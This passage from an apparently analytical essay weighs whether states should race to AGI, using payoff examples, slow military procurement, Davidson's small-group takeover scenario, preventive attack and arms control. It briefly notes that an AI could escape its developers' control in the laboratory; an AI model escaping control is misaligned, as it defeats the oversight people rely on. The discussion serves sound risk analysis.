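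The corrected table still favours racing slightly, though. If there is any chance that the rival will race, and the state's own choice doesn't affect that chance, racing has the higher expected payoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need to claim that racing provokes the rival. Suppose the rival races with 80% probability if the state does, and with 30% probability if it doesn't. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and holding back is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1. These probabilities are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the payoffs beyond their order. But the example shows that the case against racing rests heavily on whether restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China didn't yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence, so American restraint may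 still help keep China from racing.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a similar model that can explicitly represent slow integration. In the model, the value of being first includes the benefits of adoption, and later benefits count for less. The second country also gains by adopting what the first developed.

Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100, reaching it second is worth 20, and a crash programme raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The programme is worth 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16. If slow integration delays all these benefits by ten years and leaders discount the future by 5% a year, the programme is worth only about 10. A country that valued avoiding the added danger at 12 would then race if integration was fast but not if it was slow. If both countries raced, neither would improve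 its chance of being first, and both would bear the danger.

Delay alone therefore reduces the temptation to race by about 40% in this example. It would fall much further if the second country could copy most of the benefits. If being second were worth 80 instead of 20, the crash programme would be worth only 4 even without delay.

### Preparing for a rival's lead

A state could also prepare to withstand a rival's lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) borrow this idea from the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

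Slow integration makes this more practical, because a rival's new forces should show up in factories and exercises before they are ready. But countermeasures must go through the same slow steps. If a rival's programme takes 36 months and becomes visible after 12, a countermeasure begun then that takes 30 months arrives in month 42, six months too late. One that takes 20 months arrives four months early. A country that wants to withstand a rival's lead therefore needs much of the same fast procurement that Horowitz and Kahn recommend.

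A country also needs defences that don't depend on warning, such as backup communications and spare data centres, which would help against hacking. Jackson (2026) adds in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive edge, because AI accidents would do less damage to the better-prepared country.

### Davidson's warning about slow armies

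Slow integration could make one kind of takeover easier. Tom Davidson, who studies very fast AI progress, explains how in *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*. If technology advanced 30 times faster than in recent history, a three-year delay in procurement would leave the armed forces with equipment about 90 years out of date. Davidson suggests that a company, or a clique in government that bypassed normal procurement, might then need only $10 billion to defeat a military that spends $1 trillion a year.

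The $10 billion figure is a guess about how much a lead of 30 to 100 years is worth. It isn't an absurd budget, since at $800 each it would buy 12.5 million guided drones, nearly four times as many as Ukraine now uses in a year. The group would have more trouble making, testing and hiding the weapons than paying for them. It could avoid the Pentagon's budget cycle, but it would still have to manufacture its inventions before they were of any use.

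Even so, Davidson identifies a real gap in the sceptical case, since a small group can avoid many of the obstacles that slow official forces. Nuclear weapons, Fearon's main protection, would also be little help here, because a government can hardly use them against people seizing its own capital. The group might not need many new weapons if it could hack the military's communications or take over the government's existing drones.

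Davidson offers three possible remedies: much faster procurement, probably with AI doing some of the work; slower technical progress until procurement is both fast and safe; and closer monitoring for secret weapons programmes. Monitoring looks the most useful, since it helps at any speed of progress. Faster procurement could backfire if it let a few officials approve and control new weapons on their own, because that would give a clique inside the government the opportunity he fears.

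### Reasons to hurry

Slow integration can also lead a government to start sooner. If leaders want a capability in service by 2031 and expect integration to take three years, they need the AI by 2028. They could push the laboratories harder, and they could also begin the work that doesn't require better AI, such as cleaning up data, opening interfaces and building test ranges.

Under the formula for the length of a lead, saving a month on integration adds as much to the lead as gaining a month in the laboratory. A government convinced by the sceptics might therefore keep racing but concentrate on integration instead of research. Testing would be an obvious target, because leaders can cut it with an order, whereas factories take years to build. Dropping a 12-month test programme would gain as much time as a year's lead in research.

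Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's traditional processes. Their advice had no real consequences, but the Pentagon has taken a similar step by setting a 30-day target for fielding new models.

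### What leaders believe

If integration is slow, a lead in the laboratory is worth less in the short term. Leaders may not act accordingly, either because they don't know how long integration takes or because they think AI will remove the delay.

Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for peace than its actual effects. He expects armed forces to need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely, but he still worries about preventive attack, in which a state uses force to stop a rival's progress before it becomes a threat. Such an attack could involve missile strikes on data centres, sabotage, hacking or the assassination of researchers.

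Slow integration both reduces and increases the danger of a preventive attack. A state that expects years of warning has less reason to attack at the first rumour of a breakthrough. But slow integration also gives a frightened rival more time to act. If the leader needs three years to turn a breakthrough into weapons, the rival has three years in which an attack might still work, whereas it would have no time if the breakthrough became decisive overnight. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and slow integration could prolong that uncertainty.

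Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a preventive war might not happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research, then steal the results and put them to use faster. China would then have little reason to bomb the laboratories.

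But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that it or China might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis. A weaker state that feared for its nuclear forces might also let software decide when to launch them.

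A leader might race to AGI even if a decisive advantage seems unlikely. Suppose a president thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival's AGI would be decisive within months, and considers that outcome 100 times as bad as the cost of a crash programme. If the programme would prevent it, the expected benefit is five times the cost. Evidence from tanks, radios and Maven might justify lowering the estimate from 20% to 5%, but hardly to below 1%, where the programme would no longer be worth its cost. However, if the programme also added five percentage points to the chance of an equally bad disaster, such as losing control of the AI, the added risk would cancel the expected benefit.

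Public claims about AI affect these estimates. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's own version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI, because an insecure rival may believe it. He admits that governments have little influence here compared with companies that exaggerate to attract investment.

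### Time for agreements and safety work

The years between an AI breakthrough and its full military use could give governments time to negotiate. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, explain that agreements on AI are difficult because civilian and military AI often look the same, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart could expose military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as separate hardware for military AI, that would make the difference visible.

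A model in a data centre could be for medicine or for war, but the drone factories and naval exercises involved in integrating AI into a military are easier to interpret. Inspectors could therefore check limits on the number of autonomous weapons more easily than limits on the models inside them. They would still struggle with weapons that look the same before and after a software update. Arms control agreements have also taken years to negotiate, so governments would have to start negotiating well before the weapons appeared.

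Slow integration gives safety work less extra time than the full length of the delay, because much of the danger arises before the armed forces receive a model. An AI could escape its developers' control while still in the laboratory, for example. Slow procurement gives engineers longer to study the model they are fielding, but it doesn't slow the laboratories, which by then have moved on to newer models.

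Racing speeds up development, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Most methods of checking whether a model is dangerous are also useful only if the developer is willing to stop when a check finds that it is. Slow integration helps only indirectly, if governments conclude from it that a few months' pause in the laboratory would do them little harm.

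Speeding up any step of adoption leaves less time to reach agreements and gives a rival less warning before a new capability enters service. Clearing a backlog of security files has these effects too, but it does little harm to safety, unlike cutting live trials. Early use of AI in low-risk jobs can even improve safety, because people learn how the software fails while mistakes still do little damage.

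A government could therefore adopt AI faster without racing to build AGI. It could fix its data, buy software it can replace later and train its staff, while still testing weapons fully and supporting limits on the most dangerous research. A rival might still misread this as preparation for war, particularly if the new software controlled missiles. The government could reduce that risk by starting with logistics, maintenance and defence against hacking, and by telling the rival which decisions humans would still make.
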